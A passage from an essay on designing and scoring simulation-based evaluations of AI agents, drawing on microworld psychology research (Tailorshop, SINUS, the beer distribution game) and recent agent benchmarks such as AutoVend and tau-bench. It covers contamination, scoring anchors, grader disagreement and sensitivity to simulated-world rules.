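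The habit of setting all inputs to zero and waiting, which shows what a system does by itself, explained the benefit better than varying one input at a time. People who came from MicroDYN did this 5.2 times on average while exploring Dynamis2, compared with 1.9 times for people without that practice. The estimate of 40 per cent is rough, because the advantage only just reached significance. The researchers also looked for the waiting strategy only after their original explanation had failed. Even so, a battery of small systems can apparently teach part of what a harder simulation requires, provided that some of the small systems change by themselves.

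### Do short tasks cover enough for agents?

If agents follow the same pattern, a battery of similar short tasks should give steadier scores than one long simulation but cover less. The repeated runs support the prediction about steadiness, since agents' scores varied far less on 500 programming tasks than in E-Commerce Bench.

How much a set of short tasks covers depends on what the tasks have in common. Every MicroDYN system adds up the separate effects of its inputs, which is why the strategy of changing one input at a time works so well. The strategy fails when two causes work only together. If a machine starts only when someone presses two buttons at once, pressing each alone suggests that neither does anything.

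*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) compared people and language models on both kinds of system. When any one of several objects could produce an effect, people and the stronger models mostly tested one or two objects at a time, which was often sufficient. When objects had to act together, many models did much worse, while the best human participants still got everything right. A test battery with only the first kind of system would have given these models consistently high scores and missed this weakness.

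A strategy that indicates understanding in people may also be weaker evidence of it in agents. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) classified agents' experiments as strategic, repeated or random, with random experiments being those that changed several variables at once. Guidance increased the share of strategic experiments, but models that explored more strategically did not necessarily do better on the task, in contrast to the 0.97 among students.

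One possible reason is that an agent can calculate. Suppose it sets A and B both to 1 and X rises by 4, then sets A to 1 and B to −1 and X stays the same. The two effects add up to 4 and their difference is 0, so each must be 2. The agent has found both effects without varying either input alone. Few students would do this in their heads, but it is easy for a model that can run code. Evaluators who score agents on the one-at-a-time strategy would mark this as poor exploration.

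### Memorised tasks and familiar worlds

Agents can also take shortcuts that no student could. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's tasks and solutions. This problem is called contamination, and its best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested what models could recall about a task when given only its identification number and a few fragments of the problem description, without the code. Every model showed clear signs of prior knowledge on more than 65 per cent of the tasks, and could recall details of the actual fix or of the tests that check it on more than 18 per cent.

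The benchmark also has flaws unrelated to memory. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check from 2024, which found that the problem description or its comments already contained the answer for about a third of successful solutions. It also cites OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed. In 59.4 per cent of them, the benchmark's tests were at fault, not the model. OpenAI has since stopped reporting results on this benchmark.

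None of these faults would show up as low reliability, so high reliability does not rule them out. A model that remembers a fix can produce it in every run, and a faulty test can reject the same correct solution every time. Both make the score more consistent.

Designers of new benchmarks can check whether agents are copying memorised solutions. *SWE Atlas* (2026), whose tasks include reorganising code and writing tests, compared agents' successful solutions with the official ones and found far less similarity than memorisation would produce. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model can still benefit from indirect traces. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data, which can all remain in the training material after a developer removes the original questions. The survey *Autonomous Research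 Agents* (2026) warns that agents with web access may also find the answer during the test.

A model can't recall answers to tasks written after its training data was collected, but its developer can still train it to the test. An evaluator could change every number in MicroDYN and the same strategy would still work. Likewise, a developer who trains a model on thousands of environments built like a benchmark may teach it a method that works on every new task of that type and on little else.

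Schoppek and Fischer's experiment would be a good way to measure transfer between tasks. Suppose practice on imitation programming tasks raises a model's score in a business simulation by 2 points, and the same amount of practice on business simulations raises it by 20. Transfer would then be 10 per cent, and most of the model's gain on the programming benchmark would be specific to that kind of task.

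Models can also overfit to a long simulation. E-Commerce Bench always simulates the same year with the same suppliers, so a model trained on many runs could learn which suppliers to avoid without learning to recognise fraud. Evaluators could prevent this by changing the suppliers and the demand formula. But if a test has only one world, a leak would compromise the entire test, whereas a leaked task in a battery of 500 affects only one result.

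### The case for each design

The best reason to use short tasks is that they can isolate a cause. *Failing to Explore* (2026) used tasks whose difficulty can be adjusted in small steps, and found that models up to GPT-5 settled too early on a mediocre solution and did worse than simple search methods. Splitting the same number of attempts into several independent searches helped, as did regular summaries of what the model had tried. Newer models may explore better, but the method is still useful. In a simulated year of trading, the same fault would appear only as lower assets, which bad bargains and cash shortages can also cause.

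Short tasks are also quick to repeat. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a shop's customers in conversations lasting a few minutes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in 61 per cent of single attempts and solved 25 per cent of the tasks in all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61 per cent on every task, it would have solved only about 2 per cent of them in all eight. The model was therefore dependable on some tasks and not on others, and an evaluator can then investigate which.

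Long tasks reveal failures that build up. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) consists of 46 computer tasks that can take hundreds of steps. The agents tested often got individual steps right but failed to keep making progress, to check whether they had finished, or to stay within the budget. A long run can also show whether an agent learns from experience. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, notes that separate tasks cannot show whether doing one makes an agent better at the next.

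Short tests would be enough if long tasks were only chains of short steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) examined this idea with a simple formula, where r is the chance of getting one step right:

chance of completing H steps = r^H

Success followed this pattern in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Over ten steps, an agent with r = 0.99 succeeds 90 per cent of the time and one with r = 0.995 succeeds 95 per cent of the time, so an evaluator would need hundreds of short tasks to tell them apart reliably. Over 300 steps, they succeed 5 and 22 per cent of the time, a difference that is much easier to detect.

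The formula is less useful for a simulated business. It assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, but a trader can recover from a bad purchase. It also assumes a constant risk per step, but the same study found that the risk of failure rises as a run goes on. Short tests would then overstate how dependable agents are on long tasks.

### A mixed battery

Like Schoppek and Fischer, Funke and colleagues recommend a varied set of complex tasks. An invented example shows what evaluators could gain. Suppose a battery of short tasks has a reliability of 0.95, and the ability it measures correlates at 0.5 with success in the work that matters. A long simulation has a reliability of only 0.69, but what it measures correlates at 0.8 with that success. Chance error reduces each correlation by the square root of the reliability:

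short battery: 0.5 × √0.95 = 0.49

long simulation: 0.8 × √0.69 = 0.66

The less reliable test predicts success better here because the other test measures too little of what matters, and greater reliability can't make up for that. If the two scores correlate at only 0.3, their best weighted combination would correlate with success at 0.73. The gain from combining them would shrink if both tests measured much the same thing, so adding more tasks of a kind already in the battery would help little.

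MicroFIN was designed to offer more diverse tasks than MicroDYN, but Funke and colleagues object that its formal framework is so general that it could describe any task. It therefore gives designers little guidance on which tasks to include. For a test of business agents, designers could choose tasks based on the demands of the work. Short tasks could each cover one demand, such as spotting a dishonest supplier, finding two causes that work only together, noticing growth that happens without any action, or paying bills before revenue arrives. Several different simulated years would then show whether an agent that passes the short tasks can meet all these demands at once. If it passes the short tasks but goes bankrupt in a simulated year, the evaluators know that it has trouble combining the skills or keeping them up over time.

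## Analysing the simulation and its scoring

Every simulation in a test battery is a computer program, and programs contain errors. Anyone who has the code can look for errors before a person or agent takes the test. Reading the code can reveal what the score rewards, what score a test taker gets by doing nothing, and whether a shortcut leads to a high score. Researchers need records of actual runs to learn whether test takers find the shortcut, and which abilities they rely on when they don't.

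### Errors in the shirt factory

Süß and Kretzschmar report that the researchers changed the Tailorshop program slightly after the Berlin students' first year with it, because that year had revealed problems with the score's validity. In *Optimization as an Analysis Tool for Human Complex Problem Solving*, Sager, Barth and colleagues (2011) later translated a 1980s version of the program into equations. They found two errors, which may not be the problems that the Berlin team corrected.

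One error concerns delivery vans, which raise demand. The program limits the effect of advertising, so spending more than 4,500 a month achieves nothing further, but it sets no limit for vans. The number of shirts that customers will buy in a month is at most:

1.25 × (demand ÷ 2 + 280) × e^(−price² ÷ 4,250)

Each van adds 100 to demand if the shop is in the suburbs. At a price of 50, the last factor is about 0.56, so each extra van can raise sales by 1.25 × 50 × 0.56, or 35, shirts a month. This gain stays the same however many vans the shop has, and Sager and colleagues found that a manager who kept buying vans could increase profit without limit.

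None of the 174 participants whose runs were analysed discovered this. People discovered it only in a related study, where they could repeat the simulation several times. An error that did no harm in a test of first-time players could therefore decide the ranking of agents that have trained on the simulation.

The other error is a misplaced term in the formula for wear. The program divides the money spent on maintenance by the number of machines, but it counts each large machine as a hundred-millionth of a machine. A manager therefore has to spend about 2,940 a month to keep ten small machines at full capacity, but almost nothing to keep ten large ones there. Two managers who neglect maintenance equally can get different results because they bought different machines.

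### The best possible year

Sager and colleagues also calculated how well each participant could have done. For every participant and every month, they took the factory exactly as it stood and had a computer search for the decisions that would lead to the highest company value at the end of the year. This made 174 × 12, or 2,088, separate problems. They call the result "how much is still possible", and its fall over a month is the cost of that month's decisions:

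cost of a month's decisions = best possible final value before them − best possible final value after them

This measure avoids a weakness of counting the months in which the company grows. A new small machine costs 10,000, but the program immediately values it at no more than 8,000, so the month of purchase may count as bad even if the machine has paid for itself by December. The new measure also counts a mistake only against the month in which the manager made it, so an early mistake does not lower the scores of all later months.

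At the start of the year, the best possible final value averaged about 398,000. By the start of the last month, the participants' decisions over eleven months had reduced it by about 177,000 on average, to 221,000. The average loss was between 13,000 and 19,000 in every month, so no single period was responsible.

The optimum is a harsh standard because the computer calculated it using information about future months. The optimal plan was to buy much of the raw material for the second half of the year in month 6, when a unit cost about 5.2, because the price would be between 6.8 and 8.0 for the next four months. Participants had no way of knowing that, so falling short of the optimum does not always mean they planned poorly.

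The computer may also have missed the true optimum, because its method stops at a plan that no small change would improve, even if a quite different plan would be better. A program that can rule out better plans ran out of memory after seven hours, even when only two months were left to plan. To get any answer at all, the researchers also had to fix the number of vans at what each participant had chosen.

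Sager, Barth and colleagues (2010), in *Optimization to measure performance in the Tailorshop test scenario*, argue that participants fell so far short of the optimum that a small error in it hardly matters. This is reasonable for the average participant but less so for the best ones. When the researchers allowed only whole numbers of machines and workers, the best year they found averaged 340,000 instead of 398,000. A manager who finished with 330,000 would look almost perfect measured against 340,000 but well short measured against 398,000. Engelhart, Funke and Sager, in *A Decomposition Approach for a New Test-Scenario in Complex Problem Solving*, used a new simulation and a method for breaking its optimisation problem into parts.

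### Three anchors for a score

A final company value of 221,000 means little without three other figures. The value reached by doing nothing is the effective starting point of the scale. The value reached by following a simple rule shows how much a test taker can earn without the planning the test is supposed to measure. The optimum shows how much room for improvement remains.

Sager and colleagues published the Tailorshop's equations and starting values, which are enough for a rough estimate of what a manager would finish with by closing the factory immediately. The factory is worth about 250,700 at the start. A manager who dismissed the eight workers in the first month, sold the machines and the van, and left the money in the bank would finish with about 251,000, which is 30,000 more than the average participant could still reach at the start of the last month. A few disastrous runs may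 have pulled that average down, but many participants would apparently have done better to close the factory.

However, "doing nothing" can mean different things. A manager who kept the workers on at the lowest wage but bought no material for them would finish with only about 110,000. The choice matters when researchers place a score on a scale from 0 (doing nothing) to 1 (the optimum):

position = (score − doing nothing) ÷ (optimum − doing nothing)

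On a scale where the idle factory's result is 0 and the optimum of 398,000 is 1, a score of 221,000 becomes 0.39. If the closed factory's result is set to 0 instead, the same score becomes −0.20.

On some agent benchmarks, an agent can score well above zero by doing nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) summarises Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues' 2025 audit of ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, and seven had flaws in how they checked the results. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of airline booking tasks. This can happen because an airline's agent should refuse many requests, and refusing leaves the booking database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. Each of these tasks may be reasonable, but checking only the database doesn't show whether the agent justifiably refused or failed to act. An agent that passes 60 per cent of such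 tasks has covered only (60 − 38) ÷ (100 − 38), or 35 per cent, of the distance between doing nothing and a perfect score.

### Twenty vending machines and an inventory rule

AutoVend, which Shi and colleagues published in October 2026, allows a comparison with both lower anchors. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and 20 empty vending machines at places such as factories, campuses, apartment blocks, hotels and offices. It chooses from 1,372 products, and its orders reach a shared warehouse in about three days. Goods earn nothing until someone takes them to a machine, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The agent also pays a fixed fee of 80 yuan a day, rent for stored goods, and a fine of 1,000 yuan for every expired item a customer buys. Its score after 180 days is its cash plus the cost price of all unexpired goods.

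An agent that never ordered anything would pay only the daily fee and finish with 40,000 − 180 × 80, or 25,600 yuan.

The simple rule is the restocking program that Shi and colleagues ran alongside the agents. It uses a textbook method for deciding how much to stock. The method weighs the profit lost when a product runs out against the cost of a leftover item:

share of demand situations to cover = profit lost per missing item ÷ (profit lost per missing item + cost per leftover item)

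If each missed sale loses 2 yuan of profit and each leftover drink costs 0.50 yuan, the program would stock enough to meet demand 2 ÷ (2 + 0.50), or 80%, of the time. It estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks weekly, drops products that sell badly, and tries small price changes.

| | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Position (doing nothing = 0, rule = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 25.6 | 0 |
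| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 0.58 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 0.66 |
| Inventory rule | 211.0 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 1.53 |

All 15 agent runs ended with more than the starting capital, and Kimi K3 more than doubled its money on average. But the rule earned far more than four of the five models, and without that comparison the agents' results would look like success. The rule used only information that the agents could also look up, so its lead did not come from secret knowledge of demand. However, the people who wrote the rule had also designed the simulation and knew which costs mattered most.

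The agents made some mistakes that a stock rule is designed to prevent. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent someone back to a campus machine one day after the previous visit to add four items. The machine had earned about 5 yuan since then, and the new visit cost 35 yuan. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for a month, although 2,158 were already in the warehouse. These examples come from particular runs and don't show how much of the gap such mistakes caused.

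No one has published an optimum for AutoVend, but the best possible result is probably well above the best agent's. Shi and colleagues compared each agent's prices with the best prices a search could find for the same products and stock. GPT-6.1 Sol's prices earned about 30 yuan less gross profit per machine per day, or roughly 109,000 yuan less over the whole run. It also put some products in the wrong machines, and rearranging them would have improved its score for product choice by several per cent.

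### Are the simulated customers realistic?

Shi and colleagues modelled AutoVend's customers on six months of sales from 99 real vending machines. To check the model, they re-estimated it using only earlier records, then used it to predict eight later weeks of sales at 67 machines, with the products actually on the shelves as input.

The model predicted total sales well, coming within 0.7 per cent of the real figure. Its predictions for one machine in one week were much less accurate, with errors that added up to 47 per cent of the units sold. A simple forecast that repeated each machine's average from the previous four weeks had errors of 56 per cent, so the model was only slightly better. The model was fairly good at predicting which products sell, with about 15 per cent of predicted sales in the wrong category.

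This check assumed normal prices and neutral weather. The designers chose the customers' responses to price and weather themselves and did not check them against sales. Yet agents may charge anything from half to double the normal price, and the published demand formula has a strange consequence at the upper end. Expected purchases at a machine are proportional to:

U × W ÷ (U + W)

Here W is the combined attraction of everything on the shelf, and U is the weight of the option to buy nothing. For a full machine with the most popular products at normal prices, we can set W to 1, which makes U about 0.03. Doubling every price reduces W to between 0.09 and 0.19, depending on the type of site. But W is still several times U, so purchases fall by only 11 to 23 per cent. Profit per item rises to between 2.7 and 4.3 times its former level, so gross profit at least doubles.

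Customers at a real vending machine are very unlikely to pay double in such numbers. The vans in the Tailorshop pose a similar problem, in that a formula that works in the usual range gives absurd results outside it, and anyone who goes outside that range gets a higher score. The agents' price records would show whether any of them set prices that high. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a different response to price would change the ranking.

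### Different scores for the same runs

Scoring the same runs differently can change a result. Danner and colleagues used two scores for the Tailorshop runs of the 158 employees in their study: the total change in company value and the number of months in which the value rose. The two scores correlated at only 0.13. Extreme results strongly influenced the total change. When the researchers capped the extreme monthly values of seven participants, the correlation between total change and the figure puzzles, which test reasoning, doubled from 0.19 to 0.38.

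Many agent tests do not end with a sum of money, so someone or something has to decide whether the agent succeeded. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four automatic graders on 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, where an agent deals with the simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agents used two of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The graders were:

- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones;
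- a language model that reads the conversation and acts as judge;
- the same judge with the company's policy document;
- a simple check, without any AI, of whether the agent changed the database in a task that called for a change and left it alone in the others.

When the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 per cent of conversations. The benchmark passed 53 per cent of them and the judge passed 96 per cent, so the same agents could look mediocre or nearly perfect depending on which scoring was used. A judge that passed every conversation would have agreed with the benchmark 53 per cent of the time, almost as often as this one did.

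To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations themselves. Their labels for whether the agent had handled the request correctly matched the benchmark's scoring in 82 per cent of cases, the simple check in 77 per cent, and the judge in 58 per cent. In 11 conversations, the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The simple check caught all 11, but the judge passed them all, whether or not it had the policy document.

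The judge was the small GPT-4.1 mini, and using a better model helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations that were in fact correct. The simple check also had an advantage, because it used advance information about whether each task called for a change. A company with real customers often lacks this information, and the check can't show whether a change was the right one.

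All four graders were poor at judging whether the agent had followed the policy. They matched the human labels in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, while answering "yes" every time would have matched them in 69 per cent. These human labels are also uncertain, because the two annotators gave the same answer in only 74 per cent of cases, even after meeting to agree on their criteria.

Other work from 2026 also found errors in both kinds of grading. In Rabinovich and colleagues' study of the airline tasks, cited by Im, 8 to 17 per cent of the agents' database changes broke the policy even though the final database was correct. In Advani's study of 9,876 runs, also cited by Im, judges could tell a failed run from a successful one at most 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

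Many papers on agent evaluation give readers no way to detect such disagreement. Caban examined 55 papers, chosen to cover known problems rather than at random, and 26 of them reported no measure of how much graders agreed beyond chance. Evaluators who keep complete records can still check agreement later by having people grade a sample of the same runs.

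## Controlled experiments: what happens when the simulated world is changed

Evaluators can regrade old records, but they have to run the simulation again to learn how changing a rule of the simulated world would affect the scores. Suppose they double the delivery time in a simulated business. Most managers will earn less, but the change matters to a company choosing between two agents only if it also affects which one earns more. That could happen if one agent keeps track of goods in transit and the other does not.

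Psychologists have often changed one property of a microworld and measured the effect on scores. Most gave each version to a different group of people, so the group averages show whether the change made the task harder, but not whether the same people would have done best in both versions.

### Growth, decay and side effects

SINUS, the small system of invented creatures, has a third equation, for a population called Gaseln that the person influences through the number of Olschen:

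Gaseln next round = a × Gaseln now + 10 × Olschen

The Gaseln change only when the person acts if a = 1, but also grow by 10 per cent a round if a = 1.1. In one of the experiments in Funke's *Dealing with Dynamic Systems* (1992), 24 men worked with SINUS in three groups of eight. In the first group's version, no population grew or shrank by itself. In the second group's, the Sisen shrank by 10 per cent a round, and in the third group's, the Gaseln also grew by 10 per cent a round. Everyone explored for four blocks of seven rounds, then had seven rounds to bring the populations to target numbers and keep them there.

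A second experiment, with 24 male students, added side effects. In one version, the Sisen raised the number of Schmorken, and in another they raised the number of Gaseln as well. Funke measured the distance from the targets on a logarithmic scale, on which lower scores are better.

| Change to SINUS | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations that change by themselves | 3.86 | 3.70 | 5.18 |
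| Side effects | 2.39 | 2.86 | 4.72 |

A single change did little harm in either experiment. In the first, the reason may be that decay shrinks errors while growth enlarges them. An error of 100 Sisen left alone for seven rounds shrinks to 48, while an error of 100 Gaseln grows to 195. But the version with growth was also the only one with two populations that changed on their own, so the number of such populations may have mattered instead.

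The men's diagrams of what affects what were about equally good in all three versions, so growth apparently made SINUS harder to control but not harder to understand. Side effects seemed to harm both control and understanding. A possible explanation is Müller's finding, cited in *Microworlds Based on Linear Equation Systems* (Funke, 1993), that people who miss a side effect often assume a simpler, wrong connection that accounts for the same numbers.

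These experiments were very small. Funke calculated that groups of eight gave him only about an even chance of detecting a large effect. He tested at the 10 per cent significance level, and the result for self-changing populations narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent level. He called for replications. Because each person saw only one version, the experiments can't show whether growth or side effects changed who did best.

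### Delays in fighting fires

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied feedback delays using a simulated forest fire. The participant plays a fire chief who sees the fire on a map and sends out units to fight it. According to Funke's 1991 chapter, which summarises the experiments by Brehmer and his colleague Allard, changing the number and efficiency of the units made little or no difference as long as their total efficiency stayed the same, but even a minimal delay in feedback had disastrous effects.

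Delay is not always worse than complexity. In a study of a simulated ecosystem, Funke varied both the delay and the number of connections between variables, and the connections had the larger effect. Brehmer and Allard varied complexity without changing the connections, so the two results are compatible. Mackinnon and Wearing even found that their 32 participants did better when the system responded to a longer history of their inputs.

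Much may depend on whether people can see the delay. Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done* (2004), distinguish three sources of delay in the fire simulation:

- Units need time to reach the fire and put it out.
- There may be dead time, a wait before anything happens in response to an order.
- Reports from the units may arrive late.

Earlier experiments found that people cope with travel time, which they can watch on the map, but have considerable trouble with dead time and late reports, which they have to infer.

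Brehmer and Nählinder then tested whether people really learn the travel time. They gave ten students a series of fires, some of which needed one unit and others four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the first kind and 4.2 to the second. They also used the 40 seconds before each fire to spread their units over the forest, so that some would be close wherever it started. This made the timing less important, which partly explained their success. In a second experiment, with 40 students, the rules prevented such spreading, and the students did not distinguish between fires that needed few units and fires that needed many.

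An agent that trades goods might find a similar trick. If it always keeps three months' stock, it does not need to know how long deliveries take, and it will look like a good planner until storage becomes expensive. Designers can also either state a delay in the instructions or leave the agent to work it out from the dates of its orders. If some agents read instructions carefully and others are better at inferring rules, they could rank differently on the two versions.

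### Orders that have not arrived yet

The best-known experiment on delay is the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students about economic dynamics. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. The first three each order from the next in line and wait at least three weeks for an order to arrive, while the brewery makes its own beer. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.00. The players can't discuss their plans. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, which rises from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stays there.

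In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players. Customer demand changed only once, but orders rose and fell in waves. The brewery's orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average. The teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with the best settings Sterman could find. He had collected 48 games but dropped 37 because of errors in the players' records. Average performance across all 48 may have been even worse, if players who kept poor records also managed poorly.

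Sterman explains the waves with a rule for how people decide what to order:

order = expected sales + α × (missing stock + β × missing goods on order)

Here α is how much of a shortage the player tries to correct at once, and β is how much attention the player pays to goods already on their way. With β = 0, a player forgets an order until it arrives. Sterman compares this to a hungry guest who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first one has not come yet. On average, the rule explained 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders. The best value of β was 1, but the average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a value above two thirds.

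In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all players how demand was distributed, and the swings in orders still grew along the supply chain. Uncertainty about what customers will buy therefore doesn't fully explain the waves.

Sterman kept the delay the same in every game, so he did not measure its effect directly. But we can use his rule to calculate how different managers would fare under different delays. Suppose three managers each sell four cases a week, have the usual four cases a week on order, and want to add eight cases to their stock.

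| Manager | Delivery after one week | Delivery after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Bold: α = 1, β = 0 | Exactly right after one week | 24 cases too many at the peak |
| Cautious: α = 0.25, β = 0 | 2.5 cases short after four weeks | 3 cases too many at the peak |
| Bold, but counts orders: α = 1, β = 1 | Exactly right after one week | Exactly right after four weeks |

With the long delay, the shortage remains until the first delivery, so the bold manager orders eight extra cases in each of the first four weeks, a total of 32 instead of eight. A bold manager with the average β of 0.34 would end up with 11 too many.

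The bold manager does better than the cautious one when deliveries are quick and much worse when they are slow. The third manager does best at both delivery speeds, so changing the delay need not reverse every ranking, only those between managers whose habits happen to suit one delay. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, a survey of such experiments, suggests shortening ordering and shipping delays, which would most help the manager who ignores pending orders.

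People may ignore pending orders because they have a lot to keep in mind. An agent can write them down or look them up, so its β needn't match the human average of 0.34. Evaluators could estimate α and β from the agent's orders, as Sterman did for people, and then predict how it would perform with a different delay.

### Labels and goals

For another experiment, Funke built a simulation of pollution from used oil. He first interviewed 32 students to find out how they thought the variables were connected, and built the system from the connections that at least 23 of them had named. In a second version, he reversed two of the effects so that they contradicted what most people believed, and kept the equations otherwise the same.

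Among the 80 students who took part, those with the familiar effects understood the system somewhat better and controlled it much better, with an average distance from the targets of 4.10 compared with 8.28. Only the 40 students who had to control all four variables received this score, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Realistic labels can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the simulated world works as people expect.

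The other students had to control only two of the variables. On average, this made no difference to how well they understood the system, but that average hides two opposite effects:

| Knowledge score | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|
| Values shown as numbers | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Values shown as graphs | 0.08 | 0.36 |

People learned more with two goals than with four when the screen showed numbers, but more with four when it showed graphs. An experimenter who used only numbers would have concluded that extra goals hinder learning, and one who used only graphs would have concluded that they help. Funke had not predicted this pattern, so it needs replication, but it is a reason not to assume that each feature of a test raises or lowers performance by a fixed amount, whatever the other features are.

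Some evidence suggests that such changes also affect who does best. Funke's 1991 chapter describes a study by Hesse in which people managed a nomadic tribe's living conditions. One version had meaningful names for the variables and the other had only letters. Intelligence test scores were related to performance in the version with letters. In Putz-Osterloh and Lüer's study of the Tailorshop with 70 students, intelligence was related to performance only among those who had a diagram of how the variables were connected. This evidence is weak, because a correlation can be significant in one group and not in another even when the true correlations differ only slightly.

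Putz-Osterloh also compared seven economics professors with 30 students in two simulated worlds. The professors ran the Tailorshop better than the students did. When both groups then managed a simulated nomadic tribe in the Sahara, the professors still knew more about the system and used better strategies, but their decisions were no better than the students'. The comparison is rough because only seven professors took part and they were older than the students, but it fits the earlier finding that knowledge of business helps in the Tailorshop.

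Microworld researchers have found it easier to link performance to differences between simulated worlds than to differences between people. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a 1999 review, reports that task complexity had a significant effect in most experiments, but no single measure of how people think or learn explained their performance.

### Two price responses and two winners

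These experiments lead to the prediction that an agent's score in a sandbox evaluation depends on the dynamics of the simulated world as well as on the agent. An agent that does well under one set of rules may do worse than its rivals under another, even if both worlds look like the same shop.

Prices give a simple example. Suppose the number of items a shop sells depends on the price p as follows:

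sales = k × p^(−e)

The constant k sets the size of the market, and e is the price elasticity. With e = 2.4, raising the price by 1 per cent lowers sales by about 2.4 per cent. If each item costs the shop c, its profit is:

profit = (p − c) × k × p^(−e)

A higher price earns more on each item but drives some customers away. These two effects balance when the margin as a share of the price, (p − c) ÷ p, equals 1 ÷ e. Solving for p gives the best price:

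best price = c × e ÷ (e − 1)

For an elasticity of 2.4, the best price is 2.4 ÷ 1.4, or 1.71, times the cost. For 3.5, it is 3.5 ÷ 2.5, or 1.40, times the cost. Now suppose an item costs ¥100 and the shop would sell 1,000 of them at that price. Three agents each have a fixed habit:

| Profit | Charges ¥171 | Charges ¥140 | Charges ¥155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 2.4 | ¥19,600 | ¥17,800 | ¥19,200 |
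| Elasticity 3.5 | ¥10,800 | ¥12,300 | ¥11,900 |

The agent that charges ¥171 ranks first in the first world and last in the second, where it earns 12 per cent less than the maximum possible profit. The agent that charges ¥140 falls 9 per cent short of the maximum in the first world. Fixed costs make these shortfalls proportionally larger. If rent and wages come to ¥8,000, the 12 per cent shortfall in gross profit becomes a shortfall of about 35 per cent in profit after those costs.

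A designer who chooses customers' response to price without sales data, as AutoVend's designers did, may therefore also be choosing the winner. Adding up the profits from both worlds would not fully solve the problem, because the agent that always charges ¥155 would then win without having learned anything about its customers. An agent that found the best price in each world would earn only about 3 per cent more in total. To find out whether an agent learns, evaluators should therefore compare its prices in the two worlds as well as its profits.

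Kleiter tried a change of this kind with people in a 1970 study, which Funke's chapter describes. Forty participants decided how much to stock of a product that spoils. In one version, demand rose when they stocked more than they had sold, and in the other it fell:

demand next round = demand now ± 0.25 × (stock − demand now) + chance

Only two people in each version made a profit. Six people failed to reach even the minimum result when extra stock raised demand, compared with 12 when it lowered demand. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance. Nobody played both versions, so it is also unknown whether the same people would have done well in each.

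### Replacing the simulated customer

The closest experiments with agents changed a person in the simulated world instead of an economic rule. In the customer-service test τ-bench, a language model plays a shop or airline customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and had four different models play the customer in all 115 shop tasks, with three runs each.

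| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The same agent scored almost nine points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer than when Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. The standard error of this gap is about 2.8 points, so it is probably real, even after allowing for its being the largest of six possible comparisons. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the newer model was better at explaining what it wanted or had seen the tasks in training. Whatever the cause, the gap is larger than the improvement many developers report from one model to the next.

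Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person took on four of 18 tasks. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. The comparable figure for the simulated customer is 50 per cent, not the 67.8 per cent in the table, because the researchers had chosen the 18 tasks so that the agent's success rates with that customer were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent.

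The five-point gap understates the differences because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. At a given level of difficulty, the agent's success rate with people differed from its rate with the simulated customer by an average of 15.1 points. In tasks where the agent had failed all five times with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time. Where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with people only 39.0 per cent of the time.

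Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be a statistical effect, because the agent probably failed some of them five times through bad luck. If researchers pick tasks because of such failures, the agent will tend to do better on the next attempt with any customer, simulated or real. This can't explain the drop from 60 to 39 per cent, since bad luck in the first five attempts would have led to a rise.

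The agent's score also depended on which people it served, and a single simulated customer cannot reproduce that variation. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

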